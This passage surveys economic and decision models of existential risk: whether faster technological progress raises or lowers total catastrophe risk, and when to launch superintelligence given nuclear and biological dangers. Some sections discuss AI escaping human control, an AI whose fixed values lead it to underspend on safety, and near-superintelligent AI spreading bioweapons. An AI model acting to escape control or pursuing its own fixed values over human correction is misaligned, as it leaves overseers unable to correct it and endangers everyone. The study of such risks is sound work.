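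The damage from mirror bacteria or replicators would depend much less on the size of the attack than the damage from nuclear weapons does. A government that wants to destroy 1,000 cities must build at least 1,000 warheads, and a treaty that halved its arsenal would save many of those cities. Halving the number of replicators in a first release would delay the result by only one doubling time, or 1,000 seconds in Drexler's example. The final damage would depend on how much the replicators could consume or infect and how soon people stopped them, and hardly at all on the attacker's resources. Physics therefore allows a self-replicating weapon to do more harm than all the warheads in the world, perhaps enough to cause extinction, though the worst cases depend on a machine or organism that no one has made.

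## Economic models of whether faster progress raises total risk

Economists have used models of the hazard rate to study whether civilisation is safer if it passes quickly or slowly through the period when highly destructive weapons are possible. Physical calculations of the damage a weapon might do cannot answer this question. Leopold Aschenbrenner drafted the first version of the best-known model alone in 2019 and issued it as a working paper in 2020. He and the economist Philip Trammell rebuilt the model in a December 2024 draft and revised it a year later. Their main finding is that faster progress can make each year more dangerous and still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

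### When risk depends only on the level of technology

In their simplest model, Aschenbrenner and Trammell assume that the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. They write A for the level of technology and δ(A) for the hazard rate at that level. A level can be dangerous because many people can engineer viruses, or fairly safe because doctors can quickly make vaccines against them. Technology keeps advancing, so civilisation passes through each level once, and the time it spends there depends on Ȧ, the speed of the advance. Cumulative risk is therefore

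∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA,

added up over every level from today's onwards.

Because the hazard rate is divided by the speed, moving through a dangerous stretch twice as fast halves the risk. In the earlier example of a hazard rate of 0.2% a year for 100 years, the chance of survival was about 82%. If technology advances twice as fast, the same stretch takes 50 years, cumulative risk falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the chance of survival rises to about 90%, assuming civilisation is safe afterwards.

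Faster progress also lowers cumulative risk if the danger grows along the way. Suppose the rate is 0.1% a year in the first half of the stretch and 0.3% in the second. At double speed, people reach the worse half after 25 years instead of 50. They would see the danger triple sooner and might well blame the faster progress, but the cumulative risk would still fall from 0.2 to 0.1. The benefit comes from reaching the end of the dangerous stretch sooner, so a country that adopts one risky technology a year early, and gets nothing else sooner, only adds a year of danger.

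Stopping progress is not safe in this model, because the hazard rate then stays where it is. At 0.2% a year, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting about 350 years and practically no chance of lasting 5,000. Going backwards would not help for long either. Aschenbrenner and Trammell imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century again.

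Growth that is too slow can also lead to catastrophe. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.2% a year divided by A, and A starts at 1. If A grows by 2% a year, the cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.1, and civilisation has a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely. If A instead rises by a fixed 0.02 a year, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. The chance of surviving the first 10,000 years would still be 59%, however, so the result matters mainly to people who care about the very distant future.

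In this model, faster progress can never reduce the chance of surviving indefinitely. It helps if the hazard rate eventually falls fast enough; otherwise civilisation is doomed however fast it progresses. Even then, faster progress could do great harm, because the catastrophe might come centuries earlier. The model also gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall, which is partly why Aschenbrenner and Trammell added government policy.

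### Why richer societies might buy more safety

In the version of 2019, Aschenbrenner divided the economy into consumption goods, C, and safety goods, H, such as locks that prevent the accidental use of nuclear weapons. The hazard rate was

δ̄C^ε H^−β,

where δ̄ sets the overall level of danger, ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk and β how strongly safety lowers it. If β is larger than ε, risk falls even if society never changes the share of its resources that it spends on safety. If ε is slightly larger, a fixed share leads to disaster, but civilisation can survive by moving more and more workers and scientists into safety. If ε is much larger and research quickly runs into diminishing returns, nothing is enough.

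The 2024 model is simpler. Technology A sets the most that society could consume, and a planner chooses what fraction x of it people actually consume:

C = Ax.

The rest pays for safety, either directly, as with systems to detect new diseases, or through income that people forgo because the government has banned something dangerous. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄A^α x^β,

so better technology always adds danger unless society responds. Let α be 1 and β be 2. If technology doubles and society still consumes the same fraction, the hazard rate doubles. If people instead keep their consumption at its old level and spend all the gains on safety, x halves, and the hazard rate is multiplied by 2 × ¼, so it falls by half.

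Society can make this trade only if β is greater than α, as Aschenbrenner and Trammell assume. Otherwise, people could lower the risk only by becoming steadily poorer, until they had given up nearly everything.

They expect people to make the trade because extra consumption loses value as people get richer, while staying alive to enjoy it becomes more valuable. The number γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 1 − 1/C, where C is that year's consumption and a life at C = 1 is barely worth living. Someone with C = 4 would give up half of a year's consumption to avoid a risk of dying that year if the risk were above 1 in 3. At C = 8 the same sacrifice is worthwhile for a risk above 1 in 7, and at C = 16 for a risk above 1 in 15.

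The hazard rate therefore rises at first, while people are too poor to want to spend much on safety, and later falls. Aschenbrenner and Trammell call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with the pollution that rises and then falls as countries develop. It would explain why humanity might be in a time of perils, with enough technology to destroy itself but too little wealth to want to pay for protection. The planner doesn't have to care much about distant generations, but γ has to be greater than 1, or the hazard rate falls too slowly for civilisation to have any chance of surviving indefinitely. Aschenbrenner and Trammell think most of the evidence supports a value above 1.

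They simulated the curve with γ at 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a starting date of 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set the present hazard rate at about 0.1% a year, and it peaks about 25 years from now. In the long run it falls by 0.4% a year, while consumption grows by 0.8% a year because the rest of the growth goes to safety. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%. A sudden leap of ten years' progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

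That is a small gain for a free decade of progress. Aschenbrenner and Trammell picked some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the date of the peak is not a forecast. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that technology keeps growing exponentially. With the same numbers, civilisation would be doomed even if technology grew in proportion to the fourth power of time.

Some evidence suggests that richer societies buy more safety. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, points to the growing share of research and spending that goes to health, and to the rising cost of complying with safety and environmental rules since 1970. But people who pay for health care mostly protect themselves, whereas preventing a nuclear war benefits everyone, including countries that contribute nothing. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that in 2020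 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Aschenbrenner and Trammell think this greatly understates the effort, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures that people take partly for other reasons.

### When safety does not keep up

Faster progress can reduce the chance of survival if it speeds up the dangers but not the protection. Aschenbrenner and Trammell illustrate this with a hazard rate of

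A/(1 + t)²,

where t is time. Better technology adds danger, while something else, such as wiser institutions, makes the world safer at a pace that technology does not affect. Suppose that A grows as (1 + t)^k, and multiply the hazard rate by 0.1 to give it a realistic size. The cumulative risk is then 0.1/(1 − k) if k is less than 1, and infinite otherwise.

| Growth of technology | Cumulative risk | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
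|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 0.1 | 90% |
| Slow (k = 0.5) | 0.2 | 82% |
| Faster (k = 0.9) | 1 | 37% |
| Fast (k = 1 or more) | Infinite | None |

Here, unlike in the earlier result, stopping is the safest choice, because protection keeps improving after technology stops advancing. Much real protection seems to work this way. For example, rival governments need time to learn to trust each other, and AI that made research ten times faster would probably not speed up that process nearly as much.

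Governments might also spend too little on safety. In a comment quoted in a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that the original model treats policy as a single decision for the whole world. Real governments compete, and each bears the full burden of its own restraint while other countries share the benefits.

A rough calculation with the 2024 simulation's numbers suggests that if governments acted as though survival were worth a tenth of its true value, they would start spending on safety about 80 years later, and the chance of surviving indefinitely would fall from 65% to about 10%. Faster growth would still help, because they would start sooner. It would not help if they never started, or if rivalry got worse as technology advanced.

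*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes another way the curve could fail. An advanced AI running the economy might weigh the risk of extinction correctly, but if its values became fixed before anyone realised that consumption adds to that risk, it might never spend enough on safety.

### Russian roulette and simultaneous experiments

A reader of the first draft noticed that, strangely, the model would give almost no risk if all future growth happened in an instant, because there would be no time for a catastrophe. In the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, another reader compared the problem to choosing between walking and running home in the rain. Running keeps you drier because less rain falls on you, but if the drops hung motionless in the air, you would hit the same number at any speed.

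The hanging raindrops represent transition risk. In 2016 the economist Charles Jones described a "Russian roulette" model of growth, in which nearly every new idea makes people richer but each has a tiny chance of causing a disaster. Suppose there are 100 dangerous experiments, each with a 0.2% chance of destroying civilisation. The chance of surviving them all is about 82%, whether they take a century or a decade. Stopping after 50 would raise it to about 90%, and Jones found that if γ is greater than 1, a society should eventually decide it is rich enough and stop. He later applied similar reasoning to AI.

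To cover both kinds of risk, Aschenbrenner and Trammell let the hazard rate also depend on the speed of technological progress, Ȧ, raised to the power ζ. If society never changes its safety policy, doubling that speed multiplies the cumulative risk by 2^(ζ − 1). When ζ is 0, only the level of technology matters and the risk halves. When ζ is 1, as in Russian roulette, the risk stays the same. When ζ is 2, it doubles, because each year is four times as dangerous and there are half as many years.

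Running many experiments at once might be more dangerous than running them one after another (ζ > 1), for several reasons. Researchers have less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next, a small group of safety specialists has to watch more of them, and two new technologies may be dangerous together even if each is harmless alone.

A world with both state risk and transition risk has a safest speed of progress. In an example with invented figures, the dangerous century described earlier has a cumulative state risk of 0.2 at normal speed, plus a transition risk of 0.05 with ζ equal to 2.

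| Speed of progress | Time taken | State risk | Transition risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 200 years | 0.4 | 0.025 | 65% |
| Normal | 100 years | 0.2 | 0.05 | 78% |
| Double | 50 years | 0.1 | 0.1 | 82% |
| Four times | 25 years | 0.05 | 0.2 | 78% |
| Ten times | 10 years | 0.02 | 0.5 | 59% |

Doubling the speed of progress lowers total risk, but going ten times as fast results in more risk than going half as fast. In their December 2025 revision, Aschenbrenner and Trammell concluded that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

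2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes the revision at length and concludes that slowing progress usually makes disaster more likely, because people can outrun risk. This conclusion is too strong because the safest rate of progress can be finite, as one of the quoted passages states, and nobody has measured whether the world is above or below that rate.

Safety policy can make faster progress less dangerous. Aschenbrenner and Trammell calculate that once a society is giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is less than 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in their simulation. Faster progress increases the danger at any moment, so the planner spends more to reduce it. But the simulated society does not start giving up consumption for safety until about 25 years from now. Until then the limit is 1, so in their example safety policy does not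 yet offset the dangers of simultaneous experiments.

They also admit that this result depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once. Testing sewage for new viruses, for example, protects against every laboratory in the area. But protective equipment has to be bought for each laboratory, so running the experiments together saves nothing.

### Whether the time of perils will end

All these models offer a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard rate eventually falls close to zero. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that it will. His paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) mainly argues against the view that reducing existential risk is astronomically more important than tackling problems such as poverty. If the risk is 20% in every century, the expected future is worth only four more centuries like this one, so preventing a catastrophe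 now saves much less than people suppose. A vast future is likely only if the dangerous period is short and the risk after it is very low.

Both conditions are hard to meet. If the risk is 20% a century, civilisation has a 33% chance of surviving five dangerous centuries and an 11% chance of surviving ten. Even if the risk then fell to 1% a century and stayed there, civilisation would be expected to last only about another 100 centuries.

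Thorstad considered the risk curve the best argument for a time of perils but did not find it convincing. *Summary* (Harris, 2023) sets out Thorstad's objections to the 2020 version of the model. It treated consumption as the source of danger, whereas the most worrying risks seem to come from technology itself. The threat of bioterrorism, for example, grows with people's ability to make biological materials, however much they consume. Thorstad also doubted that more work on safety would be enough. The technology to deflect asteroids could protect the Earth, but mining companies and armies would probably use it too, which might make an impact more likely. And real societies may not behave as well as an ideal planner.

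Aschenbrenner and Trammell agreed that people had mostly asserted the time of perils without defending it. They replied that Thorstad had criticised an earlier draft and that their new model is robust to his criticism. This answers his first objection well, because technology now raises the hazard rate directly. It answers the others less convincingly, because society can still make itself safe through spending only because the model assumes that β is greater than α, and the planner still acts ideally. The model therefore explains how a time of perils could end but gives little evidence that it will. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critical review of the 2020 version, similarly concluded that the paper should change people's minds "a bit, but not much".

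Thorstad set aside the possibility that AI would end the time of perils, and one reader of Harris's summary complained that this possibility was the main reason most people believed the perils would end. A second reader defended Thorstad, calculating that if AI permanently halved the risk from 20% to 10% a century, the expected future would only grow from four centuries to nine. A third, Wei Dai, found it hard to imagine what would keep the risk at 10% once a civilisation had defences against every known danger and no new technologies left to discover. His argument is plausible for dangers that can be defended against, but it assumes that civilisation reaches that point with the defences working.

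If Thorstad is right and the risk never falls very far, neither faster nor slower progress can save civilisation in the long run. The speed of progress would then mostly affect how long civilisation lasts and how well people live in the meantime.

### Faster science and engineered pandemics

Matt Clancy, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate whether faster science would do more good than harm if it also let terrorists design deadly viruses sooner. In his model, the yearly risk from biology jumps once science makes this possible.

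Clancy estimated that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, counting its effects on income and health over many years. Assuming the new dangers could never end civilisation, they would outweigh these benefits only if they killed more than about 0.15% of the world's population each year. That is 12 million people out of eight billion, equivalent to a pandemic that killed 1.5% of humanity every ten years.

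Clancy took his estimates of the danger from a tournament in which 170 people debated existential risks. About half were specialists in the subject, and half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median specialist gave an 8% chance that by 2050 an engineered disease would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, and the median superforecaster gave 1.5%. The yearly death rates Clancy calculated from the two groups' answers differed by a factor of 20, but both were well below 0.15%, so faster science passes this test even if the specialists are right.

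The result changes when Clancy includes the end of civilisation. The specialists' estimate of that yearly risk was 140 times the superforecasters'. If the future is worth 100 years of present human welfare, an extra 0.01% chance each year of losing it is an expected loss of 1% of a year's welfare. If the future is worth 10,000 years, the expected loss is a full year's welfare every year. With the specialists' forecasts, one version of the model finds faster science harmful if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts, that threshold is vastly higher. Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters, but his calculation mainly shows how much the answer depends on whose forecasts are right, which evidence has not settled.

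Clancy's model differs from the risk curve in what ends the danger. He worried that faster progress in biology would give terrorists weapons before AI, which is advancing mostly outside universities, could provide a defence. The period of danger would then start earlier and last longer. He also considered the case in which biology itself provides the defence, where faster science would shorten that period.

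### What the models imply for nuclear arsenals and superintelligence

Nuclear arsenals are mainly a state risk and building superintelligence is mainly a transition risk, so the same model can imply a different best speed for each.

| Model | Nuclear arsenals | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk depends on the level of technology | Speed helps if a later technology ends the danger | Speed helps if the danger passes as AI improves further |
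| Richer societies buy safety | Speed helps if wealth makes governments more willing to disarm | Speed helps if governments regulate AI more as they get richer |
| Safety has its own timetable | Speed is harmful if weapons improve faster than trust between states | Speed is harmful if AI improves faster than people learn to control it |
| Russian roulette | Does not cover arsenals that already exist | Speed makes no difference, but never building it avoids the risk |
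| Simultaneous experiments | Matters only for new kinds of weapon | Speed is harmful |
| Clancy's model | Not covered | Covered only as a possible defence against engineered diseases |

The idea that wealth brings safety has weak support in the case of nuclear weapons. The number of warheads in the world has risen and fallen like a risk curve, from a peak of about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now, while most countries became much richer. But the fall followed the end of the Cold War, and the number of usable warheads has been rising again for nine years. A smaller arsenal also does not mean a proportionally smaller chance of war. Governments may even regard spending on their arsenals as spending on safety. If wealth does not bring safety, faster growth would not shorten the period of danger.

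The case for speed also depends on how much of the present danger comes from things that already exist. In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a defender of the first draft guessed that if the current hazard rate was 1% a century, stopping all progress would lower it only to about 0.8%, because most of it came from existing dangers such as nuclear stockpiles. He was answering a reader who had used Ord's estimates, which give a 19% chance of a man-made existential catastrophe within a century. That reader thought stopping growth would cut this to between 0.3% and 4%, because most of the danger came from technologies that nobody had yet built.

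These views are compatible, because the defender was describing the danger now and Ord was including dangers that appear later in the century. Suppose continuing carries a 19% risk for one century and none afterwards, while stopping carries a 4% risk every century. The total risk from stopping is lower for about five centuries and higher after that. If stopping carries a risk of only 0.3% a century, its total stays lower for about 7,000 years. That would be a long time to improve treaties and defences, if people could keep working on safety while all other progress stopped.

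*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the monthly danger of running an AI model from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. Slowing down adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, so a delay makes people safer only if researchers use it to learn how to control AI. In a scenario with figures based on forecasters' judgements, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of permanently losing control of it. A company that first used its computing power for safety, and then followed the same path of development, could reduce that risk to 8%. The result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

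Competition could undo even a well-designed delay. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build AI as capable as people. In the model, when the market is large enough, companies keep racing even though each expects the race to leave it worse off. Giving every company more resources always makes the AI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of disaster depends on whether the market is above or below that size.

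## Models of when to build superintelligence while other dangers remain

The growth models cover the speed of technology as a whole. A narrower question is when to build superintelligence, if it could destroy humanity but could also protect people from most other dangers. Waiting gives researchers more time to make it safe but leaves people exposed to nuclear war and engineered plagues for longer. Several researchers have modelled this trade-off.

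### What a superintelligence could remove

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives a simple version of the argument for protection. A superintelligence with the right goals would pose no existential risk itself and would be powerful enough to eliminate the other sources. It might, for example, deflect asteroids or help people settle other worlds. Total risk would stop rising soon after the launch, because either a catastrophe would have happened or nothing could cause one any more.

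This conclusion follows almost directly from the definition of superintelligence, and it is less convincing for nuclear weapons than for asteroids. No government would resist removing an asteroid, but nuclear-armed states would have to agree to give up their weapons, or a superintelligence would have to take them away. Bostrom hopes that it would advise governments and help them coordinate, but the governments would still make the decision. Such help might make war much less likely without making it impossible. Only the part of the danger that superintelligence removes is a reason to hurry, since people would face the rest whether they launched it early or late.

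Bostrom expects the world without superintelligence to become more dangerous as people develop other powerful technologies. In the online discussion of his paper, one reader argued that anyone who wants to ban superintelligence should propose another way out of the present period of danger. Another answered that building it lowers existential risk only if launching it is less dangerous than several more decades without it, and he doubted that it is.

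### Balancing the two risks

Damon Binder published a minimal model of this choice in 2021. Humanity faces a constant existential hazard rate δ until somebody launches a superintelligence. With probability p, the launch destroys humanity. Otherwise humanity is safe for good. The only aim is to make the good outcome as likely as possible. If the launch takes place at time t, the chance of success is

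S(t) × (1 − p(t)),

where S(t) is the probability of surviving until then, or e^(−δt). Waiting lowers S(t), but it raises 1 − p(t) as researchers make the AI safer.

Suppose that p falls at a constant rate r. The chance of success is highest when a little more waiting would do exactly as much harm as good:

δ(1 − p) = rp.

The left side is the loss from the background danger, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded. The right side is the gain from safer AI. Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

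p = δ/(δ + r).

If the risk is already below this level, the best time to launch is now. Otherwise, the best wait is ln(p₀/p)/r years, where p₀ is the risk of launching today. The table uses a p₀ of 10% and an r of 10% a year, so launching immediately always has a 90% chance of success.

| Existential hazard while waiting | Risk at launch | Best wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% a year | About 0.01% | 69 years | 99.9% |
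| 0.1% a year | About 1% | 23 years | 96.7% |
| 1% a year | About 9% | 1 year | 90% |

Misjudging the background hazard can substantially lower the chance of success. If people wait 23 years because they believe the hazard is 0.1% a year, and it is really 1%, their chance of success falls to 79%. If they launch after one year because they believe the hazard is 1%, and it is really 0.1%, their chance is 91%, when it could have been nearly 97%.

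The best wait is longer when safety progresses at a moderate rate than when progress is very slow or very fast. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, it is 23 years if r is 10%, but only about nine years if r is 1% and about eight years if r is 50%. At 1%, waiting reduces the risk so little that the best policy is to accept a launch risk of 9%. At 50%, people soon get most of the benefit of waiting and can launch at a risk of 0.2%.

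If the hazard rate never falls below some fixed level above zero, people should eventually launch even a very dangerous superintelligence, because without it they are certain to perish sooner or later. This conclusion assumes that nothing else can reduce the hazard, but treaties and better warning systems might. If they cut the hazard from 1% to 0.1% a year, people could wait 22 years longer, and their chance of success would rise by almost 7 percentage points. Work to prevent nuclear war therefore gives people more time to make AI safe.

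### How much nuclear danger would justify haste

In this model δ includes only wars that would end humanity's prospects. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 1% a year. If every war were fatal to humanity, the best wait in the example would be a year. If one war in ten were fatal, it would be 23 years, and if one in 1,000 were, 69 years. The nuclear case for building superintelligence sooner therefore depends as much on whether humanity would recover from a war as on how likely a war is.

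One reader of Bostrom's paper made this point with his own rough figures. He put the combined chance of nuclear annihilation and similar disasters at perhaps 1% a year, but thought a nuclear war would set humanity back a hundred or a thousand years without ending it. He concluded that nobody should rush to build superintelligence to escape that danger. His conclusion fits the physical evidence, which makes extinction from nuclear war look unlikely. However, someone who thinks civilisation could never be rebuilt would have to use a much higher δ.

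A government may do this calculation differently, because a war that destroys its country is a complete loss to its leaders even if people elsewhere recover. Binder suggested that a government under nuclear threat might use a hazard rate close to 1% even in fairly peaceful times. It would then launch superintelligence at a risk of 9%, although the best level for humanity might be 1%. The two results differ without either being wrong, because the government is protecting its country, which is more fragile than the human species.

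Binder noticed that safety research can lead the frightened government to launch a superintelligence sooner. Suppose that launching would carry a 15% risk, and researchers publish a technique that cuts this to 8%. The government can now launch at once, although humanity would do better to wait. Without the technique, the government in this model would have launched about five years later at a risk of 9%, so publishing it does not always make matters worse. Publishing it does harm if a more careful developer would otherwise have launched first, or if diplomats would have used those five years to make the government feel safer.

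### McAleese's estimate

McAleese tried to put realistic figures on the same choice. Ord had estimated a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century, assuming people would work hard to prevent it. McAleese thought the risk might be 90% or more with no safety work, and guessed 50% for a superintelligence built in 2022 after a little safety work.

McAleese then estimated how fast this risk would fall. Safety research might slow as researchers solved the easier problems. But more people were joining the field, and they could study AI systems that increasingly resembled the first superintelligence. McAleese assumed that these effects would roughly cancel out and that the risk would fall by about one percentage point a year, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve.

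A year's delay therefore lowers total risk if the other dangers add less than about one percentage point in that year. Natural disasters add far less than that. Ord put the existential risk from all of them at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001% a year, so a case for haste has to rest on dangers that people create. McAleese was especially concerned about advanced synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, which people might have to face without a superintelligence's help if they delayed building one. War is a danger in itself and could also make the first superintelligence riskier.

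McAleese's rule would lead to launching slightly too early. If a launch now has a 50% chance of success and each year of delay adds one percentage point, the first year of delay raises the chance to 51%, a relative gain of 2%. By Binder's method, only a background hazard of about 2% a year would cancel this gain. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, waiting the full 50 years would give humanity about a 95% chance of success.

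The figures are guesses, and McAleese claimed only that they were roughly the right size. They are still troubling if AI advances quickly, because at one percentage point a year, a superintelligence launched in 2027 would carry a 45% risk.

### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

The best time to launch superintelligence changes greatly if the aim is to lengthen the lives of people now alive. Bostrom adopts this aim, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and sets aside the interests of people who might be born later. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that a superintelligence might cure the diseases of old age and prevent wars.

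His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If new treatments kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, the yearly chance of dying would be about 0.07%, and people could expect to live another 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

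which means that x can be as high as 97%.

That figure comes almost entirely from the defeat of ageing. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%. The nuclear threat contributes less to the calculation. About 62 million people die each year from all causes. A 0.1% yearly chance of a war that killed five billion people would add an average of five million deaths a year, and a 1% chance would add 50 million. Bostrom stressed in the discussion of his paper that a nuclear war matters here even if humanity recovers, because recovery would not bring back the people killed in the war.

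Bostrom then allows people to wait while the AI becomes safer. His rule has the same form as Binder's, but the yearly chance that a person dies replaces the yearly chance that humanity perishes. If m₀ is the chance of dying before the launch (1/40 a year), m₁ is the chance after a successful launch (1/1,400 a year) and r is again the rate at which the risk falls, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches

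(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, this comes to about 19%. Binder's model, with nearly the same rate of safety progress and an existential hazard of 0.1% a year, gives 1%. The results differ so much because the models are designed to protect different things.

Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future. With a discount rate of 3%, each year of life is worth about 3% less than the year before it. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth less than twice as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times as much. This lowers the limit from 97% to about 44%. The table gives some of his results for how long it is best to wait.

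| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3% discount rate, later life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29.1 years | None |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years |
| 95% | 50% | 4.8 years | 4.9 years | 4.2 years |

Discounting favours waiting in these examples because it reduces the value placed on life after the launch. If that life would be much better than life now, discounting can have the opposite effect, since impatient people want the better life sooner. Bostrom also considers people who would refuse a gamble with even chances of doubling their remaining years or losing them all. This risk aversion lengthens many of the waits, but the risk at launch can remain high. In one version, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10%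 a year, and they launch when it reaches about 21%.

### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once researchers have a system nearly ready to launch, because they can then test it directly and use it to help with their work. In his example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years and then by 25% over the following year, so a pause of 1.3 years would remove almost half of it. After that, progress slows again.

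Bostrom therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the AI quickly and then pausing before using it widely. In most of his examples, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. The advice depends heavily on the burst of safety progress at the end, for which he offers plausible reasons but no measurements. If most of the useful work has to come earlier, developing the AI quickly would be a mistake.

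The nuclear threat could be a reason to shorten the pause. Bostrom warns that AI just short of superintelligence might spread biological weapons or raise the stakes between rival states enough to trigger a major war. In one of his examples, with an initial AI risk of 80%, doubling the death rate during the pause cuts its best length from 6.3 years to 2.6. The pause could itself raise the risk of war if it made rivals more afraid of each other.

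Bostrom lists several ways in which efforts to pause AI could go wrong. Campaigning for a pause could draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify the race. If governments agreed to stop, they might accuse each other of cheating, or exempt their armed forces and move the research into secret military programmes. A leading company that used its lead time to make its AI safer would avoid many of these problems, but Bostrom noted that the leading companies were only a few months apart.

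He does not treat the models as a recommendation for any particular policy. In them, a single decision-maker can choose the date, while in reality many companies and governments are racing. They also represent the launch as one event, although AI might spread through the economy gradually.

### Objections and replies

Most critics objected to the restriction to people now alive. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, wrote that Bostrom had long influenced his thinking about AI but had now produced an argument for recklessness. He complained that Bostrom could always retreat to the modest claim that he was only exploring one moral view, while readers took away the bolder message that the world should hurry. He held Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the one that included future generations for later.

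Häggström also argued that the model replaces what people want with an estimate of what would be good for them. He thought the average person would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life if it carried even a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone. He believed developers should not launch a superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he found it elitist that Bostrom did not mention consent.

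In the online discussion, Jan Kulveit objected that people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world they can understand. Oliver Habryka argued that if earlier generations had made decisions by such a count, they would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He thought the moral assumption determined the answer before any calculation.

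To test how much the assumption matters, one reader recalculated Bostrom's results for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy to help future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's best wait is eight months, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. People willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years, lowering their life expectancy to about 1,008 years and the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. In every case the reader examined, the best wait rose to at least four years. Even a modest concern for future people therefore removes most of the argument for launching immediately.

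The same reader was disturbed that the simple model gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a deal that certainly kills 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that deal horrifying, yet the reader thought it better than the gamble, because the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom replied that he had shown only that life expectancy would rise and had never called a 97% risk acceptable, and that his later models included some factors that the simple one ignored. He added that deliberately killing people by lottery might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not.

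Other readers thought the model left out some outcomes. A small group might use superintelligence to enslave everyone else, which could be worse than extinction, or keep life-extending treatments for themselves. Some thought anti-ageing medicine might arrive without superintelligence, and Bostrom agreed that this would justify a longer wait. He wrote that even the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach if people could be made safe both as individuals and as a civilisation.

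Bostrom's main reply was that he considered the person-affecting view only one part of a plausible moral position, though worth studying separately. He also thought that governments came closer to serving their existing citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. That is a fair defence of studying the view separately, but it doesn't settle the best date. In 2003, he had argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if they made existential catastrophe less likely. Binder's model is a simple version of the analysis that the 2026 paper set aside, and it usually favours waiting until the risk is far lower.

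### Whether wealth is worth the risk

Economists have also studied how much risk people should accept in return for the wealth AI might bring. In a 2024 paper on "the A.I. dilemma", Charles Jones calculated how long a society should keep using an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom notes that the result depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.

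The reason is that γ determines whether there is a limit to how good wealth can make life. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 1 − 1/C, which is always below 1. Someone with C = 8 already has 87.5% of the maximum, so even unlimited wealth would not justify an extinction risk above 12.5%. If γ is 1, a year of life is worth the natural logarithm of C, which has no upper limit. The same person would then accept a risk of up to 77% for a thousandfold increase in consumption.

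A simplified version of Jones's problem shows the same sensitivity. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction. A society chooses when to stop using it to maximise the probability of survival multiplied by the value of each year of life afterwards. If consumption starts at C = 8 and γ is 1, the society should use the AI for 79 years and accept a total extinction risk of about 55%. If γ is 2, it should stop after about three years, at a total risk of 3%. If consumption starts at C = 16 and γ is 2, it should never use the AI.

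Jones found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also makes them live longer. Unlike extra consumption, each additional year of good life can be worth as much as the one before. If AI doubled everyone's lifespan, even people who had no use for more wealth might accept an extinction risk of almost 50%. Protection from nuclear war is likewise valuable because it gives people more years to live.

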